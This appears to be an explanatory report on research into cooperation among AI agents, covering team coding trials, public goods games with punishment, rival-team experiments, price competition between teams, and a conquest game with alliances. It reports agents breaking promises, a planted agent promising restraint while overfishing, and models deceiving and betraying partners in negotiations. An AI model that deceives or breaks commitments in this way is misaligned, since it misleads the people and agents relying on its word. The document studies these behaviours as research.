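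Team size mattered more when agents built software together. Anthropic gave teams of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to make a text-based fantasy game for the web. Each agent had its own virtual computer, and the team shared a forum and a code repository. To add to the game, an agent opened a pull request, which is a proposed change that someone has to merge into the main version.

Larger teams merged a smaller share of their pull requests, and the drop was steepest for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. In teams of 80, agents on these two models opened 876 and 980 pull requests but closed few of them. Agents often edited the same files, ran into conflicts and abandoned the work. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their changes, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents worked on shared files and still merged most of what they wrote, but the finished games were bad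 for every model.

These trials don't show that agents withheld anything. Anthropic measured how much work got merged, and an agent's change can clash with another's and fail even if the two agents share everything they know. Helping also has a downside for the helper here, because an agent that reviews or repairs another's code has less time for its own. Larger teams opened more pull requests, so they may not have produced less in total even though a smaller share of their work was merged.

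The effect of instructions also differed. Anthropic tried assigning roles, such as programmers and play testers, and putting one agent in charge as chief executive, but neither made much difference. Three short steps fully solve the zero-cost game, but a list that short can't cover which of 80 agents should change a file, or what to do when two of them already have.

Cooperation is difficult even in teams of two. In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave two agents one feature each to add to the same program, in 652 tasks where the features were compatible but usually touched the same code. Agents running on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as a single agent adding both features. The agents could message each other freely, which reduced conflicts between their changes but didn't raise their success rate. Many messages were vague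 or came too late, and agents also broke promises about what they would do.

Large teams did better when the agents' work was independent. Anthropic had 45 agents look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects, with a forum where they could share what they learned. Mythos Preview agents found 266 flaws this way, while separate agents that couldn't communicate found 21. The team used about four times as much text and could search more of the code. In the parts that both searched, the two methods were about equally efficient. But the team's agents built tools and specialised in different kinds of flaw, and if one missed something, the others could carry on with their own work.

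## Free-riding on a common pool, with and without punishment

An agent in a public goods game gets back less from each contribution than it puts in, whereas helping in the zero-cost game cost it nothing. Free-riding is therefore profitable, and several experiments have tested whether agents will pay to punish it.

### How the game works

Each of *n* players starts a round with *e* tokens and decides how many to put into a common pool. The game multiplies the pool by *m* and splits it equally among all players. A player *i* that contributes *c<sub>i</sub>* ends the round with

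payoff = *e* − *c<sub>i</sub>* + (*m*/*n*) × (all contributions added together)

where 1 < *m* < *n*. Because *m* is above 1, every contributed token makes the group richer. Because *m* is below *n*, the contributor gets back less than it paid.

Suppose four players have 20 tokens each and *m* = 1.6. Each contributed token becomes 1.6 tokens, split equally, so every player receives 0.4. The contributor loses 0.6 and the other three gain 1.2 between them. The table shows what one player earns if the others each contribute everything or nothing.

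| Others who contribute | This player contributes 20 | This player keeps 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32 | 44 |
| 2 | 24 | 36 |
| 1 | 16 | 28 |
| 0 | 8 | 20 |

A player always earns 12 more by keeping the tokens than by contributing them. If all four players keep their tokens, each ends with 20, but if all four contribute, each ends with 32. A lone free-rider gets 44, and the other three get 24 each.

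The common-pool game is a prisoner's dilemma for more than two players. Long and Teplica used a version of it to test self-recognition. Joint scoring removes the dilemma, because a player who contributes everything ends up with 12 fewer tokens but raises the team's total by 12. An agent that gives weight *α* to its own result and the rest to the team's total should contribute whenever *α* is below 0.5.

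*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) describes experiments with these same numbers in which people start by contributing about half their tokens and then gradually give less. When they can punish each other, they contribute more. Teo had six sizes of the open model Qwen 2.5 play the game, and their contributions stayed flat or rose. The models didn't contribute less even in the last round, after which nobody could respond to free-riding.

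### What it costs to deter a free-rider

Suppose the players see what everyone contributed and can then pay one token to take three from another player. The free-rider gained 12 tokens by not contributing, so the others can cancel its gain by spending 4 tokens in total. If they spend more, the free-rider ends up worse off than if it had contributed. For example, if the three contributors spend 2 tokens each, the free-rider loses 18 and ends with 26, compared with the 32 it would have had by contributing.

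Punishing leaves each punisher with 22 tokens for the round instead of 24. They recover the 2 tokens only if the free-rider contributes in later rounds, which is worth 8 tokens a round to each of them. But a contributor that leaves the punishing to the other two receives the same 8 tokens and pays nothing. Punishing is therefore also a contribution that agents can free-ride on, which economists call the second-order free-rider problem.

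In a group of four, one agent could reasonably punish a free-rider alone, because it would spend 5 tokens and get back 8 from a single round of the former free-rider's contributions. In a group of seven with the same multiplier, free-riding gains about 15.4 tokens, so deterring it takes 6 whole tokens. Each of the others gains only about 4.6 tokens a round if the free-rider starts contributing, so a lone punisher would need two rounds to break even. An agent that punishes in the last round can't recover the tokens it spends.

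Some experiments also let players pay one token to give another player one. These rewards are a weaker incentive per token than punishment, since a group of four would have to pay a contributor more than 12 tokens to outweigh the gain from free-riding. But they are much less wasteful, because a reward only transfers a token, while each token spent on punishment destroys four, one from the punisher and three from the target.

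### A choice between two groups

*Corrupted by Reasoning* let agents choose whether to join a group that allowed punishment. Seven copies of one model played for 15 rounds, with 20 tokens each per round and a multiplier of 1.6. At the start of every round, each agent joined one of two groups, each with its own pool. Members of both groups could contribute, but only members of the second could then spend tokens to reward or punish each other. Each token spent gave another member one token or took three away. Every agent in either group had another 20 tokens for this second stage and kept whatever it didn't spend. Without rewards or punishments, an agent earned 52 tokens a round if everyone contributed fully and 40 if nobody contributed.

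The agents couldn't talk to each other. They saw what the others had done in the previous five rounds, but the labels changed each round, so they could punish a low contribution but couldn't track a particular free-rider across rounds. The prompt explained the rules and gave no goal.

| Model | Average contribution (of 20) | Chose the group with sanctions | Contributed 5 or less | Punishments per reward | Earnings per round |
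|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% | 0.06 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0% | 0.50 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0% | 0.05 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% | 0.00 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70.5% | 29.5% | 0.88 | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 0.71 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 42.9% | 7.2% | 0.22 | 43.7 |
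| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 51.4% | 0.08 | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 69.3% | 0.60 | 39.8 |

The first four models, which answer without extended reasoning, contributed 69–94% of their tokens, while the five reasoning models contributed 27–63%. Most figures are averages over five runs, but o1-preview and high-effort o3-mini had only one run each because of cost.

The researchers sorted the models into four types. All four non-reasoning models reached high contributions and sustained them. Contributions from o1-mini declined towards zero, and it increasingly left the group that had sanctions. At low and medium effort, o3-mini contributed a fixed amount, such as 10 tokens, whatever happened. o1-preview and high-effort o3-mini swung between contributing and free-riding.

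Llama-3.3-70B contributed about as much as the people in the 2006 experiment that this one is based on, who averaged 18.3 tokens. But those people punished 1.66 times for every reward they gave, while Llama gave about 17 rewards for every punishment.

Punishment can substantially reduce earnings. With an average contribution of 12.6 tokens and no punishment, high-effort o3-mini agents would each have earned about 47.5 tokens a round. They earned 37, less than if nobody had contributed or punished. The missing 10.6 tokens correspond to two to three punishment tokens per agent per round. The researchers report that models that more often joined the group with sanctions generally earned more, but medium-effort o3-mini always joined it and earned less than o1-preview, which joined it less than half the time.

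### What the agents wrote about contributing

Each agent had to justify its decisions, and GPT-4o sorted the justifications into 15 kinds of reasoning. When deciding how much to contribute, the cooperative type argued for cooperation in 91.5% of cases and for free-riding in 0.1%, compared with 28.1% and 28.3% for the declining type. One o1-mini agent concluded that "the optimal strategy to maximize personal gain in this setting is to free-ride".

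That agent had understood the game, but Llama's reasoning was less sound. In one round it decided to contribute everything to "maximize the project's earnings and, by extension, my own payoff", although in a group of seven each contributed token returns only 0.23 to the contributor. It had a better reason too, which was that a large contribution might attract rewards, and Llama agents did hand those out freely. Llama also contributed about 94% of its tokens whether the multiplier was 1.2, 1.6 or 2.5, so it seems to have largely ignored how much it lost by contributing. Some of the cooperation in this experiment may have come from models that misjudged their own interests.

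These texts may not give the real reasons for a decision, either. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026), one model treated one kind of counterparty differently from how other models did, but its written reasoning didn't clearly connect this to the relevant fact about the counterparty. An agent's behavior when the incentives change is better evidence of its reasons.

### Whether reasoning still leads to free-riding

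Even the original results only partly support the title of *Corrupted by Reasoning*. As o3-mini's reasoning effort went from low to medium to high, its average contribution rose from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6 tokens, though its free-riding was also most common at high effort. All the reasoning models came from OpenAI, so the experiment can't separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of how OpenAI trained them. The wording also mattered, as o1-mini's free-riding fell from 69% of decisions to 46% in a single run that described the game as a community project.

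*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Ten of the 38 games measured cooperation, and three of those were public goods games. Which developer made a model was a better predictor of its cooperation than whether it reasoned. Claude Haiku 4.5 had nearly the same cooperation rate with extended reasoning (39.3%) as without it (39.8%), and Gemini 2.5 Flash's rates were 26.5% with it and 28.5% without. These comparisons are the most useful because the two versions of each model played the same opponents.

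Comparisons between cheap and expensive models are less reliable. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time and GPT-5 Nano only 1.5%, but Opus 4.6 played only against fixed strategies such as "always cooperate", while GPT-5 Nano also played against other models. OpenAI's small models still fit the old pattern, in which models that reason before answering cooperate less. GPT-4o Mini, which does not, cooperated 50.3% of the time, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini and 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, which do.

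Newer reasoning models can also be selective about whom they help. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 cooperated about 91% of the time with partners that played generously and 18% with partners that tried to exploit them. Such agents would probably contribute to a common pool only as long as the others did.

Newer studies don't consistently link reasoning to free-riding, although some reasoning models still cooperate very little. None of these studies repeats the choice between a group with sanctions and one without, so it's unclear whether a 2026 reasoning model would choose the group with sanctions.

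A model can also contribute for most of a game and then stop when punishment is no longer possible. In Affonso's ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first round and more than half the time in the ninth, but never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the tenth round. A short trial that ends without warning would not reveal this difference.

### Giving one agent the job of punishing

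One way around second-order free-riding is to give one agent the job of punishing. Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, using groups of five agents with 20 tokens each and a multiplier of 1.6. They told the agents to maximise their own earnings. In some groups, one agent was the manager and saw every contribution, while the others saw only the total. The manager could spend up to 10 tokens a round on punishment, and each token spent took three from the agent being punished. A free-rider gains 13.6 tokens by keeping all 20, so 5 tokens of punishment are enough to deter one free-rider and the full budget can deter two. The manager still paid for the punishment out of its own earnings.

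Without a manager or any messages, groups of Claude Sonnet 4.5 contributed half their tokens on average, Grok 3 contributed something in 16% of decisions, and Qwen Plus never contributed. With a manager, Grok contributed in every decision and Qwen in 56–76%, depending on how the group got its manager. Seyedin and colleagues conclude that enforcement gets models to contribute when they would otherwise free-ride.

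The comparison doesn't isolate the manager's effect, because agents in the groups with a manager could also talk to each other. In a separate experiment without managers, allowing messages alone raised Grok's contribution rate to 95% and Qwen's to 62%, so most of the improvement probably came from talking. These rates count any contribution above zero, so an agent that gives one token looks as cooperative as one that gives 20. The results are also noisy. Gemini 2.5 Flash contributed in 96% of decisions in one experiment without managers or messages, and in 55.5% in another such experiment.

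When agents can write their own rules, they also seem to prefer leaving punishment to someone else. *Internal vs. External* (2026) had agents deliberate about rules for three environments, one of them a public goods game. In 30 runs, they never proposed that an agent should pay to punish another. They proposed many penalties, but always for the system or an overseer to impose, so the agents would pay nothing to enforce them.

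Punishment between equals came last among eight versions of a simulated market that Ng and Shen (2026) ran with 18 DeepSeek-V3 agents in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*. The agents had to trade for the goods they needed, and a partner could take the goods without delivering its own. In the punishment version, agents could anonymously give up one unit to take three from a cheat. Honest agents in that version earned 685 units over 200 rounds, compared with 1,209 in the version without any such mechanism.

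Second-order free-riding, which Ng and Shen blame, can't be the whole explanation. If everyone leaves punishing to the others, nobody punishes, and the market should do about as well as one without punishment. The honest agents were already far behind, with 189 units against 318, in the first 50 rounds, before Ng and Shen added any cheats. Perhaps they punished each other too much, or the threat of anonymous punishment made them trade less. Each version had only one run, so chance may also have contributed.

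Punishment takes the fewest tokens when it works quickly. *Bias Cascade* (2026) describes a public goods game in which agents punished low contributions early, and the group then kept contributing more without further punishment. In the four-player game, if 6 tokens spent on punishment turned a free-rider into a contributor for the next ten rounds, each of the other players would gain 80 tokens. If the group had to repeat the punishment every round, it would spend 60 tokens over the same period.

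### One uncooperative agent in a group

Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025), in *The Subtle Art of Defection*, planted an uncooperative agent in a game where four agents shared a resource, such as the fish in a lake, for up to 12 rounds. In each round the agents talked and then decided how much to take. The planted agent followed a turn-by-turn plan that another part of the system updated as the conversation went on. For example, it might promise restraint while overfishing. The table shows how many rounds the resource lasted on average.

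| Model | Four cooperative agents | One agent uncooperative |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 12.0 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12.0 | 5.2 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 10.0 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| Mistral-Large | 6.7 | 4.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.0 | 1.0 |

With GPT-5-mini, planting an uncooperative agent reduced the average catch per agent from 120 to 55. Mistral-7B ran out of fish in the first round with or without the planted agent, so its results don't show what effect that agent had. Llama-3.3-70B sustained a common pool well in *Corrupted by Reasoning* but often exhausted the fish stock here, even without an uncooperative agent. This may be because agreeing to contribute everything is simpler than working out how much four agents can safely take.

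The resource collapsed fastest when the planted agent took more than its fair share, often while speaking politely, or rushed to take its share first. It lasted longer when the agent lied about its intentions, and longest when the agent harmed others only after they had overfished.

In a public goods game, a free-rider can only hold back its own tokens, but a greedy agent can empty a shared lake even if everyone else keeps to the limit. A rapid collapse therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the other agents stopped cooperating. The planted agent was one of four, so it made 25% of the decisions about how much to take. With GPT-5-mini, only 17% of decisions exceeded the sustainable limit, so the planted agent could have made all of them. With GPT-4.1-mini, 34% did, so at least one other agent must have overfished too.

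Public goods games give a better idea of whether free-riding spreads. Seyedin and colleagues put one Qwen agent in a group with four Claude agents. The agents could exchange messages but had no manager. Over 20 rounds, they contributed in 99.5% of decisions. If Qwen had never contributed, the figure could have been at most 80%, so the Claude agents got Qwen to contribute instead of learning to free-ride from it. In mixed groups with both Qwen and Grok, those two drifted towards contributing nothing by the last round.

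The payoffs suggest why a second free-rider makes such a difference. In a group of five with one free-rider, each of the four contributors ends the round with 25.6 tokens, more than the 20 they would have if nobody contributed. With two free-riders, each of the three contributors ends with only 19.2, so they would be better off if nobody contributed.

The damage from free-riding may depend on the other agents in the group as well as the number of free-riders. A single free-rider may be harmless among reliable partners but do more damage when another agent already contributes less reliably. Without a manager, contributions also became at least nine percentage points less frequent in a group that had Qwen but not Grok. That group included DeepSeek V3, which contributed in only 64% of decisions when it played with copies of itself.

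Agents that can choose their partners are better protected from cheats. Ng and Shen added cheats to their market in three stages, until 16 of the 34 agents never delivered what they promised. Even in the version without a mechanism against cheating, honest agents' earnings fell by only 11%, from 318 units in the first 50 rounds to 283 in the last 50. Each agent had a record of how its past partners had behaved and could refuse to trade with the cheats. Contributors to a common pool can't shut out free-riders this way, because the pool pays every member the same share.

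## Whether a rival team makes teammates cooperate

Teammates use up resources when they punish free-riders, but a rival team might discourage free-riding without that loss. Many people believe that an outside opponent unites a team, and some experiments with people support this. The evidence for AI agents is weaker. Two of three small models cooperated more when they had both teammates and rivals, but perhaps only because the researchers had told them to raise their team's score. When people played a pricing game, the effect of a rival depended on how teammates divided the profit.

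### How a rival can make contributing worthwhile

In the four-player common pool described earlier, a player gains 12 tokens by keeping its 20 instead of contributing them. Suppose two such groups compete, and each member of the group with the larger pool wins 40 tokens. If one player's contribution raises its group's chance of winning from 30% to 70%, contributing earns that player 16 tokens on average, more than the 12 it gives up. If the group is already well ahead and the contribution only raises the chance from 90% to 95%, contributing earns the player only 2 tokens on average, so it still does better by free-riding.

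People do seem to cooperate more when their team has a rival. *Between-group competition and human cooperation* reports that competition between groups greatly increased contributions to a common pool, even when the groups changed every round, so loyalty to particular teammates can't explain the increase. Players also earned more on average, whereas punishment usually costs more than it brings in. *Group-Level Selection Increases Cooperation in the Public Goods Game* (Eckel, Fatas and colleagues, 2016) found very high contributions when the lowest-earning groups had to stop playing.

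### The super-additive experiment

Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, tested whether repeated meetings and group competition together make AI agents more cooperative than either condition alone. Six copies of one model played prisoner's dilemmas in pairs. According to the prompt, each earned 3 points if both cooperated and 1 point if both defected. If only one defected, it earned 5 and the other earned nothing. The prompt used the names "action_a" and "action_b" to avoid hinting at which choice was cooperative.

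A match could last several rounds, and either agent could leave after any of them. Every five rounds, each agent wrote a plan, criticised it and revised it. The tournament had three versions:

| Version | Who played whom | Matches | The agent's goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated meetings | Everyone played everyone, without teams | 15 | Highest personal score |
| Group competition | Two teams of three, playing only against rivals | 9 | Highest group score |
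| Both | Two teams of three, with everyone playing everyone | 15 | Highest group and personal score |

Tonini and Galke ran each version five times with each of three small open models, Qwen3, Phi-4 and Cogito. The table shows how often the agents cooperated.

| Model | Moves counted | Repeated meetings | Group competition | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | All | 22% | 23% | 32% |
| Qwen3 | First in each match | 27% | 26% | 39% |
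| Phi-4 | All | 21% | 13% | 43% |
| Phi-4 | First in each match | 29% | 29% | 43% |
| Cogito | All | 50% | 59% | 55% |
| Cogito | First in each match | 61% | 71% | 65% |

Phi-4 cooperated twice as often when repeated meetings were combined with group competition as it did with repeated meetings alone. Qwen3's increase was smaller, and both models still defected in most moves. Cogito cooperated most with group competition alone. Tonini and Galke suggest that it understood the game less well, because it did worse on questions about the rules and its opponent's behaviour. Its overall cooperation rates of 50–59% are also close to the 50% expected from choosing at random between two unfamiliar labels.

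The first-move results are less certain than they look. The margins of error for Qwen3 and Phi-4 in the combined version are about 8 percentage points, which is what 150 independent moves would give. But the moves weren't independent, because they came from only five tournaments and the agents carried their plans from one match to the next.

### Why the two conditions together did more

The idea comes from research on human evolution. In *Super-additive cooperation*, Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues (2024) simulated populations whose members passed on their strategies, and found that neither repeated meetings nor group competition reliably sustained cooperation on its own. With repeated meetings alone, cooperation first spread through the exchange of favours. It then collapsed as strategies appeared that gave more to stingy partners and less to generous ones, and even less cooperative strategies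 replaced those. Group competition alone usually failed because the groups became too similar for the cooperative ones to have much of an advantage.

Combining repeated meetings with competition between groups worked much better, because repeated meetings gave cooperation a way to start and competition favoured groups in which it hadn't yet collapsed. Efferson and colleagues also had people from two groups in Papua New Guinea play a game in which one player could give money to another, who could then give some back. The researchers doubled every gift. Players made larger first gifts to members of their own group and responded to them more generously, as the combined simulation had predicted.

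This explanation can't apply directly to the AI agents, because the models didn't change during the tournaments and losing teams didn't disappear. A simpler explanation is that only the combined version gave agents a teammate to cooperate with. Two teammates earn 6 points between them if both cooperate, 5 if one does and 2 if neither does, so an agent trying to raise its team's total should always cooperate with a teammate.

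Phi-4's results fit this explanation. It cooperated in 13% of moves when it played only rivals. If it cooperated with rivals at the same rate in the combined version, and all matches were equally long, it must have cooperated with teammates 88% of the time to average 43%. Tonini and Galke report that the increase came mainly from matches between teammates.

But this makes the experiment weak evidence about rivals. The combined version added a rival team to the repeated-meetings version, but it also added teammates and a group score, which can remove the dilemma between teammates even without a rival. To isolate the rivals' effect, the researchers would need a version in which three teammates play each other for a group score with no rival team.

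The experiment also can't show that the effect was super-additive (larger than the two separate effects added together), because it lacked a baseline with neither repeated meetings nor group competition. Every version allowed several rounds per match, so agents in the "group competition" version also had repeated meetings, though not with teammates.

Tonini and Galke hid the opponent's identity and team in the first round, and treated cooperation in that round as cooperation with a stranger the agent would never meet again. But the match could continue, so an agent might cooperate first in the hope that its opponent would cooperate in return.

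An agent might also hope that a stranger was a teammate. In the combined version, two of an agent's five possible opponents were on its team. If the match lasted only one round, cooperating with a teammate would add 1 point to the team's total if the teammate cooperated and 3 if it defected. Cooperating with a rival would reduce the total by 2 points if the rival cooperated and 1 if it defected. Cooperating with a stranger would therefore raise the team's total on average if fewer than 43% of strangers cooperated.

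Qwen3 cooperated on 39% of first moves and Phi-4 on 43%, both close to this break-even point. This may be a coincidence, but an agent could cooperate with strangers at these rates without being especially friendly. If only the team's lead mattered, cooperating with a rival would always leave that lead 5 points smaller than defecting would, and an agent should defect against strangers.

### Price competition between teams

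A rival can also make exploiting a teammate profitable. In *Price Competition Between Teams* (Bornstein and Gneezy, 2002), two teams of three people played a pricing game. Each player named a price, and the team with the lower total received that total, while the other team got nothing. In some games the winning team split its total equally, and in others each member received the price they had named.

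Suppose prices can range from 2 to 25, the other team's total is 30, and two teammates ask for 5 each. The third member can ask for as much as 19 and the team still wins, with a total of 29. If each member receives its own price, the third gets 19 by free-riding on the low prices of its teammates, who get 5 each. If the team splits the total equally, each member gets about 9.67, so the third member's high price also helps its teammates.

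Players normally have to guess the other team's total. Suppose two teammates ask for 8 each, and the third is choosing between 8 and 11. Asking for 8 gives the team an 80% chance of winning, and asking for 11 gives it 70%. The table shows what each player can expect to earn.

| How the team divides its winnings | Third member asks for 8 | Third member asks for 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Each member gets its own price | 6.4 each | 7.7 for the third member, 5.6 for each teammate |
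| Equal split | 6.4 each | 6.3 each |

If members receive their own prices, the third gains 1.3 points by asking for more, while its teammates lose 0.8 each. With an equal split, it would lose 0.1 points by doing so, which gives it a reason to ask for 8. At the higher price, the team is equally likely to lose under either rule, but an equal split gives that member only a third of the increase.

In theory, everyone should ask for the minimum under either rule, because a team that asks for more will lose to one that doesn't. Bornstein and Gneezy found that prices approached the minimum much faster with an equal split. Kurschilgen, Morell and Weisel (2016), in *Internal conflict, market uniformity, and transparency in price competition between teams*, repeated the game with 570 people over 120 rounds, allowing prices from 2 to 25. In some markets, players knew how the other team divided its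 winnings. The table shows the average winning price per member, calculated from the players' earnings.

| Teams in the market | Players know the other team's rule | Players don't know it |
|---|---|---|
| Both pay members their own prices | 13.2 | 11.8 |
| Both split equally | 8.8 | 6.6 |
| One of each | 8.7 | 10.3 |

When both teams used the same rule, players earned more if each member was paid the price they had asked, because the temptation to exploit teammates kept both teams' prices high. Customers in such a market would pay more, even though nobody had agreed to a price floor. But when the teams used different rules, the team that split its earnings equally won more often. It earned 30% more than its rival when both teams knew the rules and 57% more when they didn't.

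Whether a company gains from joint scoring therefore depends on what its competitor does. If both companies credit members with their own prices and one secretly switches to an equal split, its earnings rise from 5.9 to 6.3 points per member each round. If the other company then switches too, both earn only 3.3. When the rules are public, the first company loses by switching even if the other keeps its scoring rule, because the other company lowers its prices in response. The first company's earnings then fall from 6.6 to 4.9.

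*Intergroup Conflict* (Bornstein, 2002) distinguishes the interests of an individual, a team and everyone together. In the pricing game, low prices help a team beat its rival, but high prices are better for the two teams together. A team whose members cooperate well can therefore leave all six players worse off, while customers benefit.

The profit-sharing rule may matter less in other markets. Raab and Schipper (2004), in *Cournot Competition between Teams*, had 168 people play a game in which firms chose how much to produce instead of what to charge. Total output was similar whether team members shared the profit equally or according to how much each had contributed. The difference Bornstein and Gneezy found may depend on their winner-take-all market, where a one-point difference in price could cost a team all its earnings.

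### Whether an attack unites a group

A rival might also unite a team through a sense of threat, even if the threat doesn't change what teammates earn from helping each other. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Yujiao Chen, 2026) tested this with 15 OpenAI models, including GPT-6 Astra. Eight or more agents in arbitrarily named groups shared points for ten rounds. Chen then gave them a made-up continuation in which the other group excluded, blamed and robbed theirs for five rounds.

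The attack had no consistent effect on how much more agents gave members of their own group than outsiders. This gap was 2.4 points larger with the attack than without it for GPT-4o, but 2.0 points smaller for GPT-5.1. In a version with a neutral third group, agents could spend 3 of their 10 points to switch groups. After the attack, every GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-6 Astra agent did so, although none of the GPT-4.1 agents had said they would. Most of the agents that left joined the neutral group.

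This is evidence against the idea that a threat alone unites agents. It doesn't show how they would behave in a contest they could win by helping each other, because supporting a teammate did nothing to stop the attack.

How group members treated each other mattered much more than the group's name. When agents could keep points for themselves, a group's name alone made them favour its members by only about 2 points out of 10. Names may have had such strong effects in the voting experiment by Del Giudice and colleagues partly because agents there gave up nothing by favouring a model family. In Chen's study, a history of ten rounds typically added another 3.5 to 8 points. GPT-6 Astra split its points evenly in almost every live game, but it favoured its own group by 5.6 points after reading a made-up history in which each group favoured itself.

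Mistreatment by teammates had the opposite effect. When two members of an agent's own group targeted it and the others went along, most models gave far less, even to members who hadn't taken part. The agent's sense of belonging recovered more when the rest of the group publicly reprimanded the two than when it received an apology or got the stolen points back. Openly objecting to a free-rider may therefore do more to keep the other members cooperating than reminding them of the rival.

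### When a rival helps a team

The pricing game suggests that a rival strengthens cooperation when teammates share the winnings and each of them can noticeably change the chance of winning. Without shared winnings, a strong enough rival can still discourage players from exploiting teammates who keep their prices low. In the earlier example, a player whose teammates ask for 5 each can ask for as much as 19 and its team will still beat a weak rival with a total of 30. Against a stronger rival with a total of 16, the player can ask for only 5 if its team is to win.

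A larger prize can encourage either cooperation or free-riding. Each member has more to gain from helping the team win if the team shares the prize. But if each agent keeps what it earns, a larger prize also makes it more rewarding to take a teammate's help and give nothing back. In the Arena, for instance, a rival team gives an individually scored agent no extra reason to repay a teammate's supplier tip.

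Competition can also make agents worse at the task. *The Energy Society* (2026) cites an experiment by Ma and colleagues in which the threat of elimination made agents in a debate compete too hard and perform worse. It also cites a simulated society by Dai and colleagues in which similar pressure led to more cooperation. Agents can win a debate without being right, whereas agents in a society can often survive more easily by helping each other.

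### From short games to a year of trading

An agent in the vending machine market faces a less clear choice than one in a prisoner's dilemma. Tonini and Galke gave their agents two possible moves, told them the payoffs and, after the first round, named the opponent's team. An Arena agent has to work all this out for itself. It may never find out that a teammate withheld a useful tip, in which case it can't respond as it would to a defection.

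The pricing game also leaves out competition between teammates, because a member who asks for less makes the whole team more competitive. In the Arena, each agent prices its own machine, so two teammates trying hard to beat their rivals could still mostly undercut each other.

Rival teams may not keep competing for a whole year, either. Yao and colleagues found that agents also tended to cooperate in a repeated game where competing sellers chose how much to produce. Two teams of such agents might keep prices high instead of trying to beat each other, which would weaken any effect of the rivalry on teammates.

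Short games can also end before some effects appear. In the experiment by Kurschilgen and colleagues, prices were about the same under every rule in the first round and diverged only as people played. Bornstein, Kugler and colleagues likewise found in *Repeated Price Competition Between Individuals and Between Teams* (2008) that prices rose over time when players received their own prices and fell when teams split the profit equally. A team of agents that cooperates in its first week of trading could still drift towards exploitation if its members keep their own earnings.

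## Temporary alliances and private channels between competitors

In the experiments with rival teams, the researchers assigned agents to teams. Agents can also form their own alliances with competitors and end them when they stop being useful. *Cooperate to Compete* examines such alliances in a conquest game. Only one player can win, but players who never negotiate rarely do.

### How the conquest game works

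The game is a simplified version of the board game Risk. Four players fight over 12 territories. Ten of these make up four regions, one in each corner of the board, and the other two are chokepoints that control diagonal movement. Each player's secret objective is to conquer two diagonally opposite regions, and the first to do so wins. Players see only the territories they hold or border.

A board with four corners has only two diagonals, so at least two of the four players must want the same pair of regions. A player who wants the other pair makes a better ally, but players can lie about their objectives.

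A player starts its turn by placing two new armies on one of its own territories, plus two more for each region it fully controls. It can then attack its neighbours, hold one private negotiation, and place up to two support armies on another player's territories. Dice decide each battle. Because support armies can't be placed on the player's own territories or saved for the next turn, the only downside of giving them away is that they make an opponent stronger.

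A negotiation lasts up to eight messages, and one deal can contain several agreements, none of which the rules enforce. For example, Green might promise to leave Yellow alone for two turns and send it two armies, while Yellow promises to attack Red.

An alliance stops benefiting one partner when the other gets close to winning. Suppose Green and Yellow, two players in a four-player game, agree not to attack each other, and this raises each one's chance of winning from 25% to 35% (all figures here are invented). Later, Green needs one more territory to win and has a 70% chance of taking it on its next turn. If Yellow keeps the pact and splits the remaining 30% equally with the other two players, it has a 10% chance of winning. If Yellow attacks and cuts Green's chance to 25%, its own chance rises to 25%. Green can work this out too, so it has a reason to hide how close it is to winning or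 to attack Yellow first.

In one published game, Yellow hid from Blue that their objectives conflicted, then made alliances with both Blue and Green. On turn 6, it persuaded Blue to attack Green. After Blue later betrayed Yellow, Yellow pretended to forgive Blue and rebuilt the alliance to get more support. On turn 17, Yellow betrayed Blue and won.

### People and models as partners

Forty students and staff from one university played 82 games, each against three AI agents. The researchers then had AI agents play from the same 82 starting positions without human players. The agents ran on six models, ranging from GPT-4.1 Mini to Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table shows Gemini 3.1 Pro separately because it was among the strongest.

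| | People | Mix of six models | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games won | 41.5% | 22.0% | 44.6% |
| Deals accepted without a counteroffer | 56.3% | 67.6% | 79.8% |
| Agreements kept | 65.4% | 70.2% | 77.7% |
| Support promises made per deal | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Support promises received per deal | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Negotiations in which the player deceived | Not measured | 20.2% | 31.2% |

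People also walked away more often. The models closed a deal in 94% of their negotiations, while people did so in either 73.5% or 83.5% (the paper gives both figures).

The researchers describe people as significantly less reliable partners than the agents. The comparison with Gemini 3.1 Pro supports this, but the gap between people and the mix of models could easily be due to chance. The difference between people and agents in how often they accepted a first offer also falls just short of the usual threshold for significance. The difference in promised support is much clearer. People received more than five promises for each one they made, whereas the models made more than they received.

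Being an easy partner may do little harm to an agent that otherwise plays well, so agreeableness may not explain why the models lost. Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted first offers most readily, promised the most support and kept the most agreements, yet it won about as often as people did. It also deceived its partners more than the average agent.

### Prompts that raised the win rate

A better test is to change only how an agent negotiates. The researchers added a sentence or two to one agent's prompt and left its three opponents unchanged, using 162 starting positions.

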